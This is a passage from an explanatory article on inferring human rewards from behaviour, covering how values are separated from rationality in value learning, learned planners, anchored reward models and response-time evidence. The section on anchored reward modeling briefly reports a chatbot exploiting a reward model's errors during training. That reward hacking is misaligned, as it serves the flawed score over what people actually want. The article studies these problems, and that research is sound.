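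This posterior can still be calibrated. If half of all people tend to choose the worse option, then among those who pick A 30 times out of 40, A is better for half. The observer is right to assign a 50% probability to A being better, but that doesn't help decide which option to give someone. An observer can therefore be calibrated without learning anything about the sign of the reward. It still learns from the same choices how strongly the person favours A and what they will probably choose next.

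A small ε often makes little practical difference. If the two possible errors are equally bad, an observer who has seen enough choices of A should still give the person A for any ε below 0.5. But ε can matter when one error is worse than the other. Suppose giving the person A gains 1 if R1 is true and loses 20 if R2 is true. At ε = 0.05, the expected result is 0.95 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05, so giving them A loses on average, however long the observer has watched.

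An observer cannot learn ε from behaviour either. Every sequence of choices has the same probability, averaged over the two rewards, whatever ε is, so even data from a whole population would not help. An observer who assumes ε = 0.5 when the true share is 1% will stay 50% confident when 99% confidence was justified. One who assumes ε = 0 when the true share is 5% will become almost certain and be wrong about one person in twenty. A poor prior on β had a less lasting effect, because more choices gradually corrected it.

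### A test with learned planners

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a neural network could learn the planner from data. They used random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had non-zero rewards. The twelve simulated demonstrators included optimal planners, naive and sophisticated discounters, short-sighted planners, and planners who were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each type had one version with Boltzmann noise and one without.

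The planner was a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates the repeated calculation of Q-values but which learns the details from data. Joint training adjusted the network and the inferred rewards together to better predict the demonstrator's actions. The observer had 8,000 demonstrations, each a complete policy for one grid, and assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way in all of them.

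This assumption does not exclude a demonstrator who consistently seeks the worst outcome. Shah and colleagues therefore trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner before starting joint training. They scored each method by how much true reward a perfect planner would obtain if it pursued the inferred reward. Averaged over all twelve demonstrators, joint training scored 86.4% of the possible reward with this initialization and 2.6% without it.

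The published table lists exactly 2.6% for all twelve demonstrators, which is odd because the methods' other scores vary between demonstrators. But a second version, which alternated between training the planner and the rewards, also failed without the near-optimal start, with scores from −8.7% to −0.8%. The conclusion that the approach fails without that start therefore does not depend on the suspicious figures.

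Joint training that started near optimality did better than the fixed assumptions Shah and colleagues tried with the same kind of network. Assuming an optimal demonstrator obtained 67.0% on average, and assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator obtained 79.7%. Most of the improvement over assuming optimality came from learning about noise. For the six demonstrators without noise, joint training averaged 87.0% and assuming optimality averaged 86.6%. For the six noisy ones, joint training averaged 85.8%, assuming optimality 47.4%, and assuming the Boltzmann model 84.8%. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that joint training discovered systematic biases.

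The network's approximations also reduced accuracy. When an exact planning calculation replaced the network, the rewards inferred from an optimal demonstrator obtained 98.1% of the possible reward. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias, and expected better planners to help. But the exact calculation assumed near-optimal planning, and it obtained less than 10% of the possible reward for two of the noisy demonstrators.

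*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) avoids learning a planner by training a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using 5,000 policies with known rewards. On the same kind of grids, the network came close to the maximum score for every type of demonstrator. It did at least as well as Shah and colleagues' method for known rewards, which had averaged 89.5% in the original study.

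Schwarzer and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that circled a point on the opposite side from its goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward scored 0.93, where 1 means being at the goal, compared with 0.96 for a policy trained on the true reward. Three methods that imitate or assume good behaviour scored below zero. An observer who has seen the same kind of behaviour with known goals can thus easily infer the goal of someone who consistently goes the wrong way. These results show that better methods can greatly reduce the approximation error, but not that joint training can find the right reward without known rewards or an assumption of near-optimality.

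### Why accurate predictions do not identify the reward

One could try to choose between explanations by testing how well they predict new behaviour. Shah and colleagues ran this test on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. The results for the optimal demonstrator without noise were as follows.

| Method | Possible reward obtained | Actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning calculation, assumed in advance | 98.1% | 25.7% |
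| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 2.6% | 72.4% |

Choosing the method that best predicted this demonstrator's actions would have meant choosing the worst reward. Several moves in a grid are often equally good, which limits every method's accuracy. Still, for all twelve demonstrators, the learned planner without the near-optimal start predicted actions 5 to 9 percentage points more accurately than the one with it.

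The learned reward is only an input to the learned planner, so it can record where the person tends to go in any form that planner can use. This seems to have happened without the near-optimal start. The inferred rewards helped to predict the demonstrator's moves in grids with new walls, but they were almost useless when given to a perfect planner as the person's goals.

A reversed pair shows the problem exactly. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then

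(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Both pairs predict the same action in every state, so any score based on predictions alone has to rate them equally.

This appears to contradict Hong and colleagues' finding that more accurate demonstrator models led to more accurate rewards, but the two studies measured accuracy differently. Hong and colleagues compared people's real behaviour with what the assumed model predicted under the true reward. Shah and colleagues compared behaviour with what the learned planner predicted under the inferred reward. An observer can always calculate the second kind of accuracy, but needs to know the true reward to calculate the first.

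The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion in *The Easy Goal Inference Problem Is Still Hard* (2015). He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer could imitate the person perfectly. To do better than the person, it would also need to know which actions were mistakes, and more accurate predictions would not provide this. Christiano therefore considers modeling mistakes the main part of the problem.

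The example with ε supports him. If someone picks A 75% of the time, an observer can match that rate without knowing what they want. To improve on their choices, the observer has to pick A every time or B every time, and which is better depends on whether the person is one of those who prefer the worse option. *Preferences as an instinctive stance*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, likewise argues that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy them, not to predict their behaviour better.

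Christiano also doubts that describing human imperfections is any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. This doubt is less convincing, because a partial account of mistakes can be useful. Reddy and colleagues' software helped people land a simulated spacecraft by correcting for one kind of false belief, although the researchers already knew where each player was supposed to land. Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains such as driving somewhere. He is much more doubtful that they work for designing a city or running a company, where it is harder to say what counts as a mistake.

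### Do people agree about what counts as a mistake?

People often judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to people as well as machines, so people must rely on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. The two call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set that an observer could use. One could be that people's choices usually serve their own values somewhat better than random choices would.

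Some experimental evidence supports the idea of shared standards. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which standard axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then had them choose between lotteries. Many of those whose choices violated an axiom they had selected then changed those choices. In the online appendix, Nielsen and Rehbeck report that 60.0% of participants selected all six axioms and 64.5% selected none of the control axioms included for comparison.

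However, agreeing that choices should be consistent does not determine the sign of a reward. Transitivity, for example, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. A person who always picked the worst option would meet this requirement, but their choices would rank the options in the reverse order of their values. To rule out such a person, the observer has to assume that people tend to choose what they value.

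The axioms themselves are also disputed. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that only a handful of experiments have tested whether people violate them by mistake or on purpose. Both of the main experimental approaches involve some "education" or "preaching", so when subjects revise their answers, persuasion may be part of the reason.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats rationality as a social norm that people learn. In this theory, people construct their preferences from memories, social context and identity, and do not maximize an underlying utility function. The paper defends this with Occam's razor, on the grounds that a theory without such a function needs fewer assumptions. The theory is a serious scientific counterpart to the indifferent planner with zero reward. If it is right, there may be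 no single fixed reward behind a person's behaviour for an observer to find.

Shared assumptions therefore help with some questions more than others. Hardly anyone believes that people generally seek what they least want, so an observer has good reason to make ε small. People disagree much more about whether a particular smoker is making a mistake or enjoying a pleasure that the smoker considers worth the risk, and general agreement about rationality will not settle that question.

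### What a narrower family assumes

The theorem applies only to families wide enough to include planners that ignore or reverse the reward. It need not hold for narrower families, and the methods described earlier all rely on this. A Boltzmann model excludes such planners by requiring β to be positive. Virk and colleagues, for example, assume a positive temperature, which leaves the reward's scale ambiguous but not its sign.

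Even a weak assumption about competence can be enough to infer which of two options is better for the demonstrator. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* assumes a no-regret learner, who must eventually favour the better option. This rules out a demonstrator who always picks the worse one.

In each case the assumption, not the data, determines the direction. Shah and colleagues' network had no rule against reversed planners, but its near-optimal starting point had the same effect. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) finds that when many workers may be either reliable or adversarial, the starting values of the reward determine its sign. This kind of assumption is easy to overlook because it appears in the training procedure, not in the list of demonstrator models.

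A narrow family also risks leaving out a real bias, as with the person who was drawn to B although A was better for them. *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggests writing particular kinds of mistake into the model, which helps only if people actually make those mistakes. Even then it may not be enough. Skalse and Abate proved that the behaviour of someone who discounts the future can fail to determine their long-term interests, even when the observer knows exactly how they discount.

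An observer can take a middle course between assuming a single demonstrator model and allowing every possible planner by using a wide family of planners with unequal weights. It then has to check how much the answer depends on those weights. In the smoking example, giving 30% to the planner that smokes regardless and 60% to the one that does what is better led to a 44% probability that the person wants to quit. Swapping those two weights raises the probability to 59%. Both sets of weights are defensible, and watching the person smoke for longer would not help the observer choose between them.

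## Which further evidence separates values from rationality

If an observer cannot work out which planner a person has from more of the same behaviour, the observer needs another kind of evidence. Several kinds could help. Each requires its own assumption, but some of these assumptions are much easier to check than others.

### Tasks with a known reward

One option is to watch the person do a task whose goal is already known. Ghosal and colleagues did this to fit β, and Shah and colleagues did it to train a planner. Such observations can also settle the sign of a reward.

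In the hardest version of the two-reward example, ε = 0.5, so the person is as likely to favour the worse option as the better one. β is equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 5, and P(R1) is still 0.50 after the person chooses A three times out of four. The same person might also choose between two options that differ by one unit, where the observer knows which is better because the options are worth points in a game.

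| Known-reward choices | Times the person picked the better option | P(R1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0.50 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 40 | 30 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.35 |

For any fixed β, let k be the probability, after the game, that the person tends to favour better options. Let p be the probability of R1 that the observer would reach if this were certain. Then

P(R1) = k·p + (1 − k)·(1 − p)

With three good choices out of four in the game, k and p are both 0.88 at β = 1, which gives 0.79. At β = 0.2 they are both 0.60, which gives 0.52. Averaging over β gives 0.65. In the last row of the table, the person usually picked the worse option in the game, so the observer starts to treat their other choices as evidence that they prefer the options they rejected.

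Forty choices of each kind, in the same proportions, would raise P(R1) above 0.999. But forty choices with an unknown reward and only four in the game give 0.87. Watching the person for longer outside the game would never raise this above 0.88, because the observer would still have only four choices from which to judge whether the person tends to choose well.

All of this assumes that β and any bias carry over from the game to the rest of life. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they do, and that otherwise the person's tendency outside the game is independent of their tendency in it and equally likely to go either way. P(R1) then cannot exceed 0.90, however many choices of both kinds the observer sees.

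The daily smoker may play a points game very well because it involves no craving. An observer who assumed they were equally rational about smoking would conclude that they smoke because they like it. A useful game has to trigger the same bias, so its designer needs some idea of what the bias is. It is also hard to check whether the result carries over from a game to other choices. As *Human irrationality* points out, to test an inference about what real people want, researchers must already know what those people want, and the researchers may have worked that out using the same wrong assumptions.

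#### A limit on how badly someone does

Sometimes an observer knows roughly how good a demonstrator is without knowing the reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from a stated limit on how far each demonstrator can fall short of the best possible behaviour. They keep every reward function consistent with all the limits, and need no formula for individual mistakes.

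The rewards are non-negative and add up to 1, as R1 and R2 do. Someone who picks A 75% of the time loses an average of 0.25 per choice under R1 and 0.75 under R2, so a limit of 0.3 on this loss rules out R2. It doesn't rule out every reward that favours B, since the loss would be only 0.15 if B were worth 0.6 and A 0.4. No limit can rule out a reward of 0.5 for each option, because nobody loses anything by choosing between equal options. Adding demonstrators may rule out more rewards, but it never brings back one that was already ruled out.

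The true reward stays in the set only if the declared limits are correct. If this person favours the worse option, a limit of 0.3 excludes what they actually want. But when the limits are correct, the approach can do better than a Boltzmann-type model with fixed values of β. Kim and colleagues construct data for which their set comes as close as we like to the right answer, while the fixed-β estimate stays wrong by a constant amount.

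### Anchors for the scale of a reward

People who compare chatbot answers often disagree. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, represent this by giving each answer a mean reward r and a spread s. The probability that someone prefers the first answer to the second is then

Φ( (r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Doubling every mean and every spread leaves this unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. It is the scale problem again, with the spread in the role of 1/β. Comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether people barely disagree about small differences or disagree widely about large ones.

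An anchor is a judgement about a single answer, namely whether it is above a fixed threshold. Suppose there are two thresholds, "acceptable" at τ₁ and "excellent" at τ₂. The shares of judgements that place the answer above them are

q₁ = Φ( (r − τ₁)/s ) and q₂ = Φ( (r − τ₂)/s )

With z₁ and z₂ for the values at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, the solution is

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

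If the thresholds are 0 and 2, and 90% of judges call an answer acceptable while 30% call it excellent, then z₁ is 1.28 and z₂ is −0.52, so the spread is 1.1 and the mean is 1.4. A single threshold would not be enough to determine both the mean and the spread, because 90% acceptance fits a mean of 1.28 with a spread of 1 just as well as a mean of 2.56 with a spread of 2.

The unit of measurement is the distance between the thresholds, which is set by convention. Anchors give a common scale only if "excellent" means the same thing in every answer. To compare people, the observer also needs the word to mean the same thing to each of them.

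Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four data sets in which annotators disagreed. With the MultiPref data and a small Llama model, adding anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, from 73.2% to between 78.4% and 82.1%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7%, but on a second test it scored 59.3%, higher than two of the three anchored versions. When they trained a chatbot against each reward model, the version with spreads but no anchors soon degraded because the chatbot learned to exploit that reward model's errors, while the anchored versions held up.

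It is hard to say how much of this comes from fixing the scale, because the models that Fang and colleagues compared against did not get the extra information in the anchor labels. Those labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. The anchored reward also reflects the judge's standards, so if the judge shares the annotators' biases, the reward will have them too, even though its scale is well defined.

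### Asking for demonstrations of a neglected feature

Imagine someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. They keep the cup upright but let it pass close to a laptop. Perhaps they don't mind, or perhaps they were too busy with the cup to think about the laptop. With the separate rationality levels for each feature i that *Robots That Know What to Ask* uses, the probability of a route is

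P(route) ∝ exp( Σ over i of βᵢ · θᵢ · φᵢ(route) )

where φᵢ measures the feature along the route and θᵢ is its weight in the reward. Only the product βᵢ·θᵢ affects behaviour. If the product for distance from the laptop is 0.1, the weight could be 1 with a β of 0.1, meaning that the person cares but was not paying attention. It could also be 0.1 with a β of 1, meaning that they were paying attention and hardly care.

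The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to hold steady whatever they are trying to control. It tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind. The likelihood then uses one set of rationality levels for the first demonstrations and another for the follow-ups:

| | Feature the robot asked about | Other features |
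|---|---|---|
| First demonstrations | low β | high β |
| Follow-up demonstrations | high β | low β |

The weights θᵢ are the same throughout. Suppose the high β is 1. If the person now keeps the cup well away from the laptop and the product βθᵢ rises to 1, the weight must be 1. If they carry on as before, the product stays at 0.1, so the weight must be 0.1. An observer who used a single β for all the demonstrations would end up somewhere in between.

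In simulations, this method generally recovered the reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features. The researchers also had 12 people guide a real robot arm. Before the follow-up demonstrations, the robot named the neglected feature, showed the route it currently preferred, or gave no guidance. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the reward got worse by 0.016 and 0.018 with the other two approaches.

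Most of that improvement seems to come from the separate β values. When the researchers weighted all demonstrations equally, the reward got worse by 0.017 even though the robot had named the feature. When they used the separate values in all three conditions, the conditions no longer differed significantly. The request still matters because it gives the observer a reason to believe the person was attending to the laptop the second time. People who had only watched the robot's route often misidentified the feature it had wrong.

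The study could not test how well the method recognizes someone who is indifferent to a feature, which is the harder half of the problem. The researchers told participants in advance that all four features mattered, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the robot always named the right feature. In the simulations with irrelevant objects on the table, a language model first decided which features a typical person would consider necessary, and the robot never asked about the rest. This saves people from pointless questions, but the robot might never ask someone with unusual values the question that would reveal those values.

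### Changing the environment

Suppose someone with β = 1 takes the bus to a park on 73% of days and otherwise stays at home. The trip is worth 1 to them, but the observer can't tell whether they enjoy the ride, the park, or some of each. If a road closure diverts the bus to a depot that is worth nothing to them, how often they take it will depend on which they enjoy. Someone who likes only the ride will still take the bus on 73% of days, while someone who likes only the park will take it on 50%.

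Many rewards can explain behaviour in one environment equally well, and which rewards do so depends on where actions lead. A reward must fit the behaviour in every environment, so observing the demonstrator in several environments narrows the set. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes earlier proofs that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. These proofs assume that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that the observer knows the size of the bonus.

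One experiment tested which environments are worth using by letting the observer choose from 100 mazes that shared the same goals. When the observer chose the most informative maze each time, it did as well with 20 demonstrations as it did with 100 when working through the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes that could not be solved because every goal was walled off. In these, the simulated demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that none of the squares it could reach was better than any other.

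In another experiment, on random decision problems, the observer saw 100 demonstrations and then acted in new environments. Its worst-case loss was 0.24 when all the demonstrations came from one environment, 0.20 when it cycled through ten very different environments, and 0.13 when it chose among those ten.

Economists often lack such variation. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has changed little. The economists estimated what buyers wanted under the existing tax and then predicted how they would respond to a lower one. Such predictions depend heavily on the assumed planner, because nobody has observed the same buyers under a very different tax.

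Changing the environment doesn't help separate values from rationality if the planner could be anything, but it can rule out particular biases. For example, if the person stops taking the bus once it goes to the depot, a fixed habit cannot be the whole explanation.

### Response times

People take longer to choose between options that are close in value. The same happens with questions of fact, such as which of two numbers is larger. In *Time Will Tell* (2018, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2021), Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer use this regularity to infer preferences without assuming anything about the shape of the noise in people's choices.

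Choice frequencies alone can mislead an observer who assumes the wrong noise model. Suppose that three times in four, A seems better to a person than B by 1, and the fourth time B seems better by 5. The person picks A 75% of the time, so an observer using the Boltzmann model would conclude that A is better, but on average B is better by 0.5.

Response times expose the problem. A difference of 5 leads to a faster decision than a difference of 1, so all the choices of B would be quicker than all the choices of A. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that A must be at least as good as B on average if

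F_B(t) ≤ [ p / (1 − p) ] · F_A(t) for every time t

where p is the probability of choosing A, F_A(t) is the share of A choices made within time t, and F_B(t) is the same for B. In terms of counts, suppose the person picks A 30 times and B 10 times. Set any time limit and count only the choices that were faster. If there are always at least as many As as Bs, the condition holds.

This holds because the choices faster than a given limit are those in which the perceived difference exceeded some size d. The condition therefore means that, for every d, A seems better by more than d at least as often as B does, so A's perceived advantage over B cannot average below zero.

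If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal preferences between options the person has never compared. Suppose someone usually picks Z over X and usually picks Z over Y. If the first choice is slow and the second is fast, X must be closer to Z in value, so the person prefers X to Y. The right measure of speed is the (1 − p)/p percentile of the response times when the person picks Z, where p is the probability of picking Z. With p = 0.75, that is the time within which they make the fastest third of those choices. By symmetry, it is also the time they take when the perceived difference in value is twice its average, so it can be compared across pairs.

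#### Separating β from the size of the reward

With a more specific model, response times can also address the scale problem. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates at a rate u, the difference in value between two options, with random noise on top. The person chooses the first option when the evidence reaches a barrier a and the second when it reaches −a. This gives

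P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2a·u)) and average decision time = (a/u) · tanh(a·u)

The first formula is the Boltzmann model with β = 2a, so a more cautious person has a higher rationality level. Choices alone determine only the product a·u. But if we count the first option as +1 and the second as −1, the average choice divided by the average time is u/a. The product and the ratio together determine a and u.

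Suppose two people each pick the better option 88% of the time, but one takes 0.76 seconds on average and the other takes 3.05 seconds. The quick person is half as cautious (a = 1 rather than 2), and the difference in value between the options is twice as large for them (u = 1 rather than 0.5).

These formulas fix the noise in the evidence at a standard level. If the noise could vary, doubling it along with a and u would change neither the choices nor the times. Comparing the two people's values therefore assumes that their evidence is equally noisy. The observer also has to subtract the time spent reading the options, which the model treats as constant for each person.

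#### Evidence from experiments

Raw response times are hard to compare because some people are slower than others and some questions take longer to read. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. It treats a faster choice as a stronger preference and fits rewards so that their differences match both the choices and this ranking.

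In simulated choices by annotators who worked at different speeds, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full data set while using only 61% to 83% of the data. A control with shuffled response times confirmed that the gain came from the timing. However, the simulation assumed the link between speed and strength of preference that the method relies on. The test with language models measured strength of preference by agreement between annotators, so it provides no evidence about timing.

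Some evidence from real choices supports using response times. Echenique and Fallah (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, applied their method to an experiment on choices over time and found that response times helped with prediction and affected the estimates of economically relevant parameters. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) describes a training method in which small errors in the response-time model do not bias the learned reward.

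None of this evidence separates a strong preference from a strong compulsion. A smoker who reaches for a cigarette without hesitating looks like someone who clearly prefers to smoke. The theorem about A and B assumes that the noise averages out to zero, so a constant pull towards B counts as part of B's value. Response times also don't help with people who tend to choose the worse option. If they decide faster when the difference in value is large, their choices and response times are the same as those of an ordinary person with the opposite values.

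### Knowing the bias

An observer who knows exactly how someone errs can use the errors as evidence about that person's reward. *Human irrationality*, cited earlier for the damage done by a wrong model, also shows that an irrational person can reveal more about their reward than a perfectly rational one.

The proof uses a single choice between two actions. The first is worth θ, which may be any whole number from 1 to N, and the second is worth 0. A perfectly rational demonstrator always takes the first action, so an observer learns nothing about θ from watching. A Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if θ is 1, 88% if it is 2 and 95% if it is 3. Each value of θ gives a different probability, so an observer who knows β and watches for long enough can work out θ exactly. An observer who doesn't know β can't, because 88% would also fit θ = 1 with β = 2.

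Systematic biases can be informative too. *Human irrationality* reports a driving simulation in which a car had to merge into another lane. There were four possible rewards, which differed in how much the driver cared about speed, so identifying the true one would provide 2 bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behavior provided less than 0.01 bits. The behavior of a driver who planned only three steps ahead provided about 1 bit, because they went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

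The researchers also simulated a range of biases in small random decision problems. With enough data, all but one of the biases led to better inferences than perfect rationality did. But this comparison used each bias at its most favourable strength, and many other settings made inference worse, so the result shows only that a known bias can help.

The same behaviour misleads an observer who assumes the wrong bias. In one grid world, a short-sighted person headed for a nearby reward because a distant one was beyond their planning horizon. An observer who assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that the distant reward could not be much better. Across the simulations, treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior.

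The observer doesn't need to know the demonstrator's bias exactly. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength often worked much better than assuming the Boltzmann model. So did confusing two forms of short-sightedness, discounting later rewards too steeply and ignoring everything beyond a certain number of steps. This is encouraging for joint inference, because an observer could include a bias that psychologists have documented and average over its strength. But these demonstrators were all simulated and had one bias each, and the researchers acknowledge that real people have a mix of biases, some of them undiscovered.

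### What each kind of evidence requires

| Evidence | What it identifies | Assumption it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Known-reward tasks | β, the bias, and whether the person tends to favour better options | The same β and bias apply when the reward is unknown |
| A limit on how badly someone does | A set of possible rewards, sometimes including the sign | The limit is correct |
| Two anchors per answer | The mean and spread of the reward, in units of the distance between thresholds | The thresholds keep the same meaning, and the judge's standards are the right ones |
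| Targeted demonstrations | Whether the person ignored a feature or does not value it | People attend to what the robot asks about, and their reward stays the same |
| Varied environments | The reward up to a constant | The type of planner and its β are known |
| Response times | Which option is better on average, and with a drift-diffusion model, β and the size of the difference | Larger differences lead to faster choices, and errors have no systematic direction |
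| Knowledge of the bias | Rewards that perfectly rational behaviour would leave ambiguous | The bias is at least of the right kind |
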